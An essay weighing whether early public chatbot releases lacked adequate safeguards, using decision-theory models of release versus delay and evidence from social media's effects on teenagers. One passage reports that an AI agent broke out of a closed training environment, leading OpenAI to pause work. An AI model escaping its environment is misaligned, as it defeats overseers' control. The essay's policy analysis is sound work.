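# Releasing chatbots to the public before adequate safeguards: the argument that it will be regretted, and the evidence

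## What the regret argument claims, and the case for releasing early

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these products from customer-service bots and from specialist tools that assume expert knowledge, and reports that the three together reached billions of monthly users by late 2025.

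OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It gained a million users in five days and 100 million in two months, according to *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025), a Psychiatric Times opinion piece by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a computer scientist. Critics such as Frances argue that companies released chatbots before adequate protections existed. The regret argument combines this criticism with a prediction that people will come to see the early releases as a mistake, as they did with some quick releases of other technologies.

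Every major chatbot launch had some safeguards. The dispute is over which ones a product had at launch, whether they were enough, and whether waiting would have produced better ones.

### The layers a launch can have

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm to users or other people less likely or less severe. Some safeguards are built into the model itself, and the main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare possible answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF can teach a chatbot to decline a request for help with a weapon, but it can also teach flattery, because raters tend to like agreement.

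A company can put a moderation filter around the model, a separate classifier that flags or blocks harmful messages. A filter that scores one message at a time may miss a conversation that becomes harmful gradually over weeks. The company can also warn users that answers may be false. If someone writes about suicide, the product's crisis response may be to show a helpline, change its tone or bring in a person.

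Other safeguards control access to a chatbot. Access limits include waiting lists, caps on use and restriction to vetted customers. Age assurance means any way of establishing a user's age, from a tick-box to an identity check or a guess based on behaviour. Companies can also test a chatbot before release, publish the results and monitor its use after launch. Testing includes red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

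OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking such measures so that an incident should occur only if every layer fails at once, an approach the company borrows from aerospace and nuclear power. If three layers each miss one dangerous exchange in ten, and they fail independently, one in a thousand gets through. But independence is a strong assumption. A long, intimate conversation may both wear down the model's training and look harmless to the filter, because no single message is alarming. In the worst case, the layers all miss the same exchanges, and one in ten gets through. A list of safeguards is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has tested them together on the kind of conversation that causes harm.

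### Four premises

Stated so that evidence can bear on it, the regret argument runs as follows.

1. Foreseeability: companies could have foreseen serious harms before they released the chatbots.
2. Feasibility: they could have built adequate safeguards within a reasonable delay.
3. Irreversibility: exposure is hard to undo once harm appears.
4. Balance: the harm that waiting would have avoided is greater than the benefit it would have cost.

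The argument depends on all four premises. If exposure were easy to undo, for example, a company could release a chatbot, watch what happened and withdraw it if necessary, so the release date would matter little.

The oldest evidence that harm was foreseeable dates from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Users felt understood even though they knew how simple the program was. It showed, in words that Ghosh and colleagues quote, "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum went further and wrote that very short contact with the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By 2022, that warning had been available to developers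 for 46 years. But ELIZA's history did not show whether one user in a hundred or one in a million would come to harm, and the case for delay depends heavily on that rate.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged caution a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls interviewing him then and quotes him as saying he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In the same interview, published in Time as *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, Hassabis compared some of his colleagues to experimentalists who do not realise "they're holding dangerous material", and said that the public are the guinea pigs. In 2025 he told the Guardian that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. The 2022 remarks are better evidence because they cannot be attributed to hindsight.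 However, Hassabis ran a competitor, and he was talking about tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, not about a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a lonely user's delusion.

The foreseeability premise would fail if nobody had described the kinds of harm that followed, or if the descriptions were too vague for engineers to act on. Weizenbaum's record makes it hard to claim that emotional attachment and delusion came as a total surprise. It is more reasonable to ask whether his warning was specific enough to design against.

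The feasibility premise would fail if the safeguards that companies added later depended on data that only public use could produce, or if a company with an extra year would have spent it on something else. The premise is stronger where a later fix, such as a helpline message, used methods already available at launch.

The regret argument depends on what counts as "adequate" safeguards, and *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 30 November 2026) suggests that adequacy is harder to establish than most critics notice. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, draws on the failure to regulate social media before its harms had spread. He writes that chatbot companies choose their own tests, decide what counts as harmful behaviour, and ask the public to trust the result. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly rely on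 such self-assessment. He contrasts this with food law, under which legislators define "safe" and national authorities take samples. Outside checks are also harder for chatbots than for social media, because a researcher can collect public posts but only the user and the company see a chat. Belli also worries about privacy, because people tell chatbots outright what advertisers on social media had to infer, and OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

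If adequate safeguards means outside audits required by law, no laboratory could have produced them by holding a product back for six months, because only a legislature can pass such a law. By Belli's own account, privacy laws for social media arrived long after the companies and their business models were established. Critics who set the standard that high have to defend a wait of years, with no assurance that lawmakers would have acted on a product the public had never seen. The case for delay is stronger if the standard is better crisis response and a working age check, because these need a much shorter wait.

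Some effects of releasing a chatbot are irreversible, even though a company can alter or withdraw a hosted chatbot overnight because it runs on the company's servers. Withdrawing it can't undo a death, take back a confession that a user has already typed, or remove the rivals that followed the company into the market. Ghosh and colleagues argue that continued investment in chatbot platforms outpaces the rules and technical protections meant to contain them, and they give sexual deepfakes as a case where the law has trailed the technology. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is the most permanent kind of release because no one can get them back once people have downloaded them. The premise of irreversibility would fail for a given harm if its rate dropped soon after a fix. It would also be much weaker if competitors had been about to launch the same thing,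 since one company's restraint would then have spared the public very little.

Judging an early release requires counting its benefits as well as its harms. Frances, whose article is mostly an indictment, grants that ChatGPT emerged as a "skillful and empathic psychotherapist" for people with mild symptoms, and as company for the lonely. A delay would have withheld that help too. Both camps usually count too much. The comparison should include only the harms that better launch safeguards would have prevented and the benefits that would have been lost during the months of waiting, since later benefits would have come anyway. The regret argument assumes that these harms outweigh these benefits. Studies of whole populations of users could disprove that assumption by finding the reverse, but collections of tragic or grateful cases cannot settle it.

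### Regret, bad outcomes and wrong decisions

People who write about the early releases often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that someone regrets the decision, that it turned out badly, and that it was wrong given what the decision-makers knew or could have found out. A surgeon may recommend an operation that 99 in 100 patients survive, lose the patient, and regret it for years without having decided wrongly. A decision can also be wrong without causing harm or regret, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

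The foreseeability and feasibility premises concern the decision to release, but the balance premise can concern either the decision or its outcome. It can mean that waiting looked better on the odds available in November 2022, or that waiting would in fact have gone better. Someone who shows in 2030 that the harms exceeded the benefits will have shown that the outcome was bad. To show that the decision was wrong, they must also show that the odds favored waiting at the time. A lack of regret would not show that the decision was right, either. A society that has reorganized its schools and offices around chatbots may struggle to picture the alternative, and the people a product harmed most may no longer be alive to object.

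Frances's article of 1 December 2025 makes all three claims. On regret, he writes that many experts who helped develop the technology have "creators' remorse". But that remorse concerns an existential danger from future machines, and a scientist may feel it without thinking that ChatGPT needed a better filter in 2022. On the outcome, he says that every differential diagnosis in psychiatry must now consider whether a chatbot caused or worsened the symptoms. Frances is an emeritus head of psychiatry at Duke University, so this is a serious clinical judgement, though he gives no rates. On the decision, he says OpenAI released ChatGPT "prematurely", before the stress and field testing that a safe public launch requires, and "deceptively", because it called the product a limited preview.

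Only the charge of premature release matters for the regret argument, and it is reasonable, since medicine tries a treatment on a limited group before offering it to everyone. The charge of deception is weaker, because a notice that a product is limited and unreliable is a warning, which is an ordinary safeguard, even if it was also good marketing.

Companies sometimes predict that they will regret their own choices. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to think and behave. In the passage, Anthropic expects parts of its approach to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". The passage is about shaping Claude's character and does not address when to release a chatbot to the public. It does show that the company thinks it is probably wrong about something,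 cannot yet tell what, and plans to revise its approach as it goes. The two sides disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to proceed.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, its doctrine of releasing successive systems early and widely so that problems come to light and developers correct them in use. The company at first withheld GPT-2, an earlier language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI later said this caution came from expecting advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump, in which case experience with weak systems would teach little and extreme care would be sensible. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, in which experience with each one is the best available way to learn how to handle the next. It calls the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending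 on which kind of progress they expected.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written after ChatGPT's launch, gives three reasons for releasing early. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) First, gradual exposure gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write rules. Second, laboratories cannot plan well in isolation, because most expert predictions in the field have been wrong. Third, mistakes do less harm early on, "while the stakes are relatively low", than they would if society's first encounter with a powerful system left only one chance to get it right.

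The claim about prediction has good support from outside the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The essay uses this example to explain why AI spreads slowly where safety matters, however, and a critic of early release can use it too, because the fact that laboratory tests miss problems doesn't mean the next step should be release to everyone.

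Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm in a year. Several hundred red teamers would almost certainly never meet a case, so OpenAI is right that such testing cannot reveal the problem. Among 100 million users there would be about 1,000 cases. A year-long trial with 300,000 people would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Spotting it would take careful follow-up, and one case would be weak evidence about causes, so a real trial might have to be several times larger. Even so, the need to learn from real use is a much stronger argument for a large trial than for a public release.

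This exposes a gap in the argument from gradual exposure. OpenAI's models became more capable gradually, but its releases reached large numbers of people about as suddenly as any product has. A school that first encountered ChatGPT in December 2022 had no time to adapt to it, even if it gained time to adapt to later models.

The argument for making mistakes early has a similar limit. An error with a weak system now is clearly preferable to an error with a powerful one later, but the regret argument compares a hasty early release with a careful early release. Someone who expects AI progress to be perfectly continuous can still think that ChatGPT should have launched with an age check.

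Outside observers have raised two further doubts. First, The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that learning from deployed products fits the company's commercial strategy. The doctrine may still be true, but this is a reason to ask for evidence that the learning took place, such as harms noticed quickly, fixes that worked, and fewer incidents of the same kind in the next model. Second, a popular release attracts money and rivals, and so may shorten the time left to prepare for stronger systems. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an outside analysis, gives the company's reply that having real systems to study also speeds up safety research and social adjustment. OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that might one day lead it to change course. It also wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent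 audits before releasing new systems. Years later, Belli complains that the industry still mostly evaluates its own work.

Another defence of release relies less on AI laboratories and more on the rest of society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience, society's capacity to withstand a disruption, adapt and recover, the most neglected protection against AI risks and say it "must become central". They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo as an end in itself. An earlier essay from the same circle, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets out the drawbacks of letting governments restrict what companies may release and proposes ways to build resilience instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024)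 treats adaptation as a complement to controls on what models can do and who can use them. That seems the more defensible position, since even a well-prepared school benefits from a chatbot that recognises a child in crisis.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* illustrates the point about resilience with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around it, including seatbelts. The analogy is fair but uncomfortable, because a great many people can die while a society adapts to a technology it has already let in. American law did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, some sixty years after the Model T.

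### What OpenAI changed in November 2026

On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the 2022 product a "bumbling preview" and said he looked to the next four years with more reservations than before (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). He expressed no regret about the launch. The same day, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) outstrips people.

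OpenAI proposes that limits on AI capability should loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure, and thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI adds that in September, after an agent broke out of a closed training environment, it paused work on its strongest models to attend to safety and security, and lost ground to competitors as a result.

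*Planning for AGI and beyond* said OpenAI would keep deploying until the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, which left others to show that it had. The new principle moves the burden of proof to the developer, which must make its case first. That is close to what critics of the 2022 launch say should have happened then. The change is smaller than it looks, though, because the earlier document already called for public standards on when to stop a training run and when a model is safe to release. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) goes further in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because OpenAI does not say where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

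The scope of these principles matters more to the regret argument than their vagueness. The thresholds concern how capable a model is, but most of the harms Frances describes come from how an ordinary model treats a vulnerable person. A company could follow both principles and still open a chatbot of modest capability to thirteen-year-olds without checking ages. OpenAI also argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories would fall behind. That is a real difficulty in 2026, when several leading companies are competing. It is a weaker excuse for November 2022, when, by Frances's account, OpenAI won its market by getting "out of the gate first".

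## When waiting is better than releasing now

A company with a finished chatbot can release it to the public now or hold it back for more testing. Releasing it now brings the benefits sooner and shows how people really use it, while waiting spares the public any harm that the tests catch. A simple two-period model shows what the better choice depends on.

### A model with two periods

Suppose releasing a chatbot brings the public a benefit B in each period. With probability p, the chatbot also does harm H in each period, where H is larger than B. If the company releases it now, any harm becomes apparent through use by the end of the first period, and the company can then prevent a share r of later exposure. Withdrawing the chatbot prevents all later exposure if r is 1 and none if r is 0, as when people have already downloaded the model weights.

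If the company instead waits one period, its tests find the harm with probability t, in which case it does not release the product. If the tests find nothing, it releases the product in the second period.

Releasing now is worth B − pH on average in the first period. In the second period it is worth B if the product is harmless and (1 − r)(B − H) if it is harmful. Waiting is worth nothing in the first period. In the second it is worth B if the product is harmless and, on average, (1 − t)(B − H) if it is harmful. A harmless product brings the same second-period benefit either way, so that part cancels, which leaves:

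value of releasing now − value of waiting = B − pH + p(t − r)(B − H)

B − pH is the public's average gain or loss from having the product one period sooner. The rest of the expression compares learning from use with learning from tests, and because B − H is negative, it favours release when r is larger than t.

If B = 10, H = 60 and p = 0.2, having the product a period sooner loses 2 on average, and the formula reduces to 10(r − t) − 2. Releasing now is better only if r exceeds t by more than 0.2. With weak tests and an easily reversed release (t = 0.2, r = 0.9), releasing now is better by 5. With strong tests and a release that is hard to reverse (t = 0.9, r = 0.2), waiting is better by 9.

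The benefit, the harm and its probability are the same in both cases, so two people could agree on how useful and dangerous a chatbot is and still disagree about releasing it, because one trusts tests and the other trusts the company's ability to reverse course. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumes a low t and a high r, and its critics tend to assume the opposite.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Before a launch, testers can type a message from a suicidal user and see whether a helpline appears, so t is high. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can also correct a bad answer quickly, so r is high too. With both at 0.9, waiting wins by 2, because the company learns nothing from public use that its tests would have missed. (If p, the chance of harm, were 0.1, release would win by 4.) A delusion that builds up over weeks of conversation is much harder to find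 in a laboratory, and for that kind of harm the model's results are more favorable to early release than most critics' views are.

### Minimax regret

The regret argument predicts how people will later judge the early releases. Decision theory defines an action's regret precisely, as the amount by which it falls short of the best action available, given how the world turns out. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1951, is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The figures below assume weak tests and an easily reversed release.

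| | Value of releasing | Value of waiting | Regret of releasing | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product harmless (80%) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Product harmful (20%) | −55 | −40 | 15 | 0 |

Releasing is worth 5 on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 55) and waiting is worth 0, so expected value favours release. But the largest regret is 15 for releasing and 10 for waiting, so Savage's minimax regret rule favours waiting.

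The two methods give different answers because the rule does not account for probability. If the chance of harm were one in a thousand, releasing would be worth about 10 more than waiting, but the rule would still favour waiting. Weighting each regret by its probability gives an average of 3 for releasing and 8 for waiting, and the gap of 5 equals the difference in expected value. Someone who wants to minimise average regret should therefore maximise expected value.

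A prediction that people will regret a release is therefore a weak argument against releasing unless the prediction includes a probability. In the table, a company that releases has a one-in-five chance of bitter regret, but releasing is still the better choice.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) preferred to call the quantity "loss" because he thought "regret" was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that people always find out what they lost. With chatbots, people are much more likely to find out what they lost from a release than from a delay. A family that blames a chatbot for a death can go to court, while someone whom an earlier release would have helped through a bad winter never learns of it. Public regret will therefore probably understate the harm done by waiting.

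The minimax-regret rule has a serious defence, because an action with a small maximum regret is never much worse than the best choice, whatever the truth turns out to be. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) recommends the rule for decisions in which nobody can give a credible probability, which describes the release decision in November 2022 fairly well.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose, for example, that the company also considers a reckless launch that reaches twice as many people and cannot be undone at all. It is worth 40 if the product is harmless and −200 if it is harmful, which makes it the worst of the three on average. Adding this option raises the largest regret of an ordinary release to 20 and that of waiting to 30, so the rule now favours the ordinary release.

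Manski replies that this inconsistency is not a fault in itself, because it does not make the rule choose an option that another option beats or equals in every circumstance. That answer is reasonable for a private decision but awkward in a public argument, where a company could make its launch look prudent by putting a riskier plan beside it. In a preface dated 1971, Savage himself listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

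The rule also depends on which harms people include in the table. With weak tests and an easily reversed release, it favours waiting whenever H is above about 43, so anyone free to imagine a larger harm can always make it favour waiting. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, address the case in which the truth may be something nobody listed. They propose setting limits on how good or bad the unlisted outcome could be, and use the precautionary principle as an illustration. This is better than letting people assume any harm they can imagine, but those who disagreed about its size will also disagree about where to set the limits.

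### What the model leaves out

In the model, the company can withdraw a harmful product but not repair it. Suppose safety work before launch would halve the chance of harm, from 0.2 to 0.1. Even with weak tests, waiting would then be worth 5, the same as releasing. This example puts numbers on the feasibility premise of the regret argument, but it supports delay only if the company would not have done the same work after release.

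The case for waiting is weaker if rivals release anyway. If half the users would have gone to an equally risky competitor, the gain from waiting would fall from 9 to 4.5 in the scenario that favors waiting most.

A harm can go unnoticed for years, or people may notice it and blame something else. The assumption that use always reveals the harm within one period is the one that most favours early release. When tests are weak and a release is easy to reverse, releasing now is better than waiting only if use has at least a 44 per cent chance of revealing the harm in time.

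### Irreversible choices and the Collingridge dilemma

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 economics paper by Arrow and Fisher, considers whether to develop a wilderness when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land is worth. Leaving the land alone has extra value, even for a planner who does not mind risk, because the planner can learn more and still build later. Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

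Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or more loosely the option value of waiting. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People who argue for delay often mention only the first two. In the two-period model, the information from tests is worth 10t to a company that waits, which is 9 with strong tests and 2 with weak ones. If t were zero, the company would learn nothing by waiting, even if the release could never be undone.

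Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) called this assumption "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. It suits a wilderness, since ecologists can study a valley without flooding it, but it is less suited to a chatbot, because some of a chatbot's effects appear only when people use it.

David Collingridge described the resulting difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, society can change a technology easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the model's terms, t is low before release and r falls as use spreads.

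Critics of early release can cite Collingridge on how hard it is to change an entrenched product, and defenders can cite him on how little anyone can foresee before a product is used. Neither side has a much stronger case on these numbers. With t and r both at 0.2, releasing loses 2 on average and waiting is worth 0, the same as never releasing. The useful response is to raise t or r, by building better tests or by keeping the release small enough to undo.

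### Gradual adoption, and Gans's reply

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the logic of irreversible choices to AI across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster", and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may find it impossible to roll back ChatGPT even if it becomes clear that it harms learning.

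In their model, each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. They start with that chance at 20 per cent and assume that a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. The best policy in the model is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. In their worked example, half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and a disaster costs a sector between one and five times its output.

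Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, while the benefits are so far in the future that a short delay barely reduces their value. The paper also finds that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. That result depends on much weaker assumptions than the 40-year figure and is more useful for judging a chatbot company.

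The long delays depend heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one in year zero, so waiting loses almost nothing at first. By their formula, no sector should adopt for roughly the first nine years under fast growth, or eighteen under slow growth. But ChatGPT spread so fast that it presumably offered people something straight away. The economists urge caution about their conclusions and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

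In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns at a fixed rate even if nobody adopts the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so society learns nothing if nobody adopts the technology.

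Gans's model also has two periods, and its planner can choose any level of early adoption. He defines an optimist as someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harms (B > pH), and a pessimist as someone who expects the reverse. He compares the best early rate of adoption with the rate a planner would choose if learning were impossible.

| How people learn of harm | Adoption reversible | Irreversible, optimist | Irreversible, pessimist |
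|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower | Faster, if learning could change the decision |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower | No change |

With B = 10, H = 60 and p = 0.2, the planner is a pessimist. If adoption is fully reversible and the planner can learn only from use, adopting at once is worth 6 on average, a loss of 2 in the first period followed by an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Staying out is worth 0. With the same B and H, adopting at once is better than staying out for any probability of harm below about 29 per cent. Gans's point is a good one, because a planner who waits for information that only use can supply will never get it.

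How far this applies to chatbots depends on the harm. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that laboratory results generalise poorly when a product interacts with human behaviour, because people respond in different ways. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to assess in a laboratory for this reason, but a missing age check is not.

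The weaker part of Gans's model is the assumption that learning grows in proportion to adoption. It implies that a trial with 0.3 per cent of users has a 0.3 per cent chance of discovering a harm. In real trials the chance is much higher. The year-long trial of 300,000 people imagined earlier would cover 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, and it would very probably include a serious case. A trial of several million would include dozens. Beyond that point, adding users exposes many more people to harm but teaches investigators little more. Gans's assumption is closer to the truth for harms that appear only with mass use, such as the effect on an entire school system.

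Gans seems to accept much of this in his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he grants that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse. He rejects a pause and asks for more small-scale experiments while there is still time to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

### Trials and speed limits

Suppose the company in the two-period model can also run a trial, opening its chatbot to a tenth of the eventual users in the first period, and that this is enough to reveal any harm. With weak tests and an easily reversed release, the trial is worth 7.7, against 5 for full release and 0 for waiting. With strong tests and a release that is hard to reverse, the trial and waiting are each worth 7, while full release loses 2. The trial does at least as well as full release or waiting in both cases, so the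 company does not first have to settle whether t or r is larger.

Several formal papers from 2026 also consider options other than releasing or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business deciding whether to adopt AI. With a pilot, the business spends a limited sum, learns things about itself that it would not learn by waiting, and can still adopt fully or abandon the idea. The paper also cites earlier research cautioning that waiting counts as an option only if the right to act later is credible. The option to wait is therefore worth less to a laboratory that may lose its market to a rival than to the owner of a valley.

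*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) considers who should get a powerful model first. A public release gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, whereas a limited early release to defenders leaves attackers a generation behind. In its study of Anthropic's step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, limited release remained the best choice across the range of costs examined. The argument is strong when the danger comes from other people misusing the model. It barely applies when the chatbot directly harms its own user, because no separate group of defenders can prepare on that user's behalf.

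*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) asks whether developers should pause for safety research early or later, when stronger models may make the research more productive. Pausing later is better only if stronger models do help and the early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the hazards left unaddressed in the meantime can outweigh the gain. What a company learns about answering a suicidal user probably remains mostly useful for later models, which favours doing that work first.

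*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. People learn about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and nobody can reverse the scaling. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm to others or stand to gain more from success. The paper proves that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how fast the technology can grow that changes as evidence comes in, gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows or wants. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The result still holds when slower growth allows more time to repair the harm, provided repair gets no easier as the technology spreads.

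For a chatbot, the natural version is a user limit that rises as monitoring reports come in. A hosted chatbot is easier to scale back than the technology in their model, so the best limit would probably be looser than theirs. The theorem doesn't specify how many users to allow at the start, and a regulator choosing that number in November 2022 would have had almost no data on how often chatbots cause harm.

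## Social media and teenagers

Critics of the early chatbot releases cite social media more often than any other precedent. Facebook is two decades old, which has given economists time to measure its effects on users.

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and spread campus by campus. At first, users needed an email address from a member college to join. It later admitted high schools and workplaces, and on 26 September 2006 it opened to anyone aged 13 or over with a valid email address. That removed its strongest access limit, because a college address is fairly good evidence that someone is a student, and a date of birth typed into a form is easy to fake.

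Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012, the year it bought the photo-sharing app Instagram. Most of its protections for teenagers came much later. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. In a 2019 slide, company researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that its researchers had asked about twelve problems, and that for all of them except body image, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

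Both sides were quoting girls' opinions about what had caused their feelings, which are weak evidence of cause. The slides are much better evidence that the company privately had a specific warning. In 2024, 18 years after Facebook opened to 13-year-olds and five years after the slide, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and mute notifications at night.

### What Facebook and Instagram do to their users

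Facebook's slow spread across American colleges created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with those at colleges that did not yet have it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the average effect of losing a job. The main reason seemed to be that students compared themselves unfavourably with other students.

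An effect of that size is small for the average student but large across a population. If scores follow a bell curve and 10 per cent of students are above the threshold for a serious problem, shifting everyone up by 0.085 standard deviations raises that share to about 11.6 per cent. That is about 16,000 more students in every million.

The Facebook in this study had no like button, and it added the News Feed only in September 2006, after these colleges already had the site. So the harm came from an early version without most of the features that critics now want removed. This weakens the argument that better design at launch would have prevented it.

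Experiments in which people give up social media find effects of similar size. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users and paid a random third of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation gave people an extra hour a day, raised their reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and left them knowing less about the news. The typical user wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for those four weeks, which suggests most people thought Facebook was good for them.

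In 2025, Allcott and colleagues published a larger experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, which covered more than 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which fits the concern about girls, but nobody in the study was under 18.

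The best evidence on younger teenagers comes from studies that follow the same children over time, and two large ones disagree. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from age nine or ten. When a child's use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to rise a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year. Neither study assigned anyone to use social media more or less, so something else in a child's life could have produced the American result or hidden an effect in the English one.

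Australia is testing a much larger intervention. Since 10 December 2025 its law has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By January 2026 the platforms had shut or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number measures compliance, and some of those children will have opened new accounts or moved to other apps. The health effects will be hard to isolate because the rule took effect nationwide on one day. Researchers can compare teenagers just below 16 with those just above, but the two groups share friends and classrooms, and the older ones had accounts before they turned 16.

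A trial in the English city of Bradford has a better design. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and colleagues planned it for autumn 2026 with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. Under the plan, an app limits randomly chosen year groups to an hour of social media a day and blocks it overnight. Restricting whole year groups matters because a child who gives up Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who still use it, while pupils who give it up together may find something else to do.

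### Haidt and his critics

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused an international rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that began in the early 2010s. He points to the timing, to the sharper rise among girls, and to the lack of another explanation that fits several countries at once. He recommends that children not use social media before age 16.

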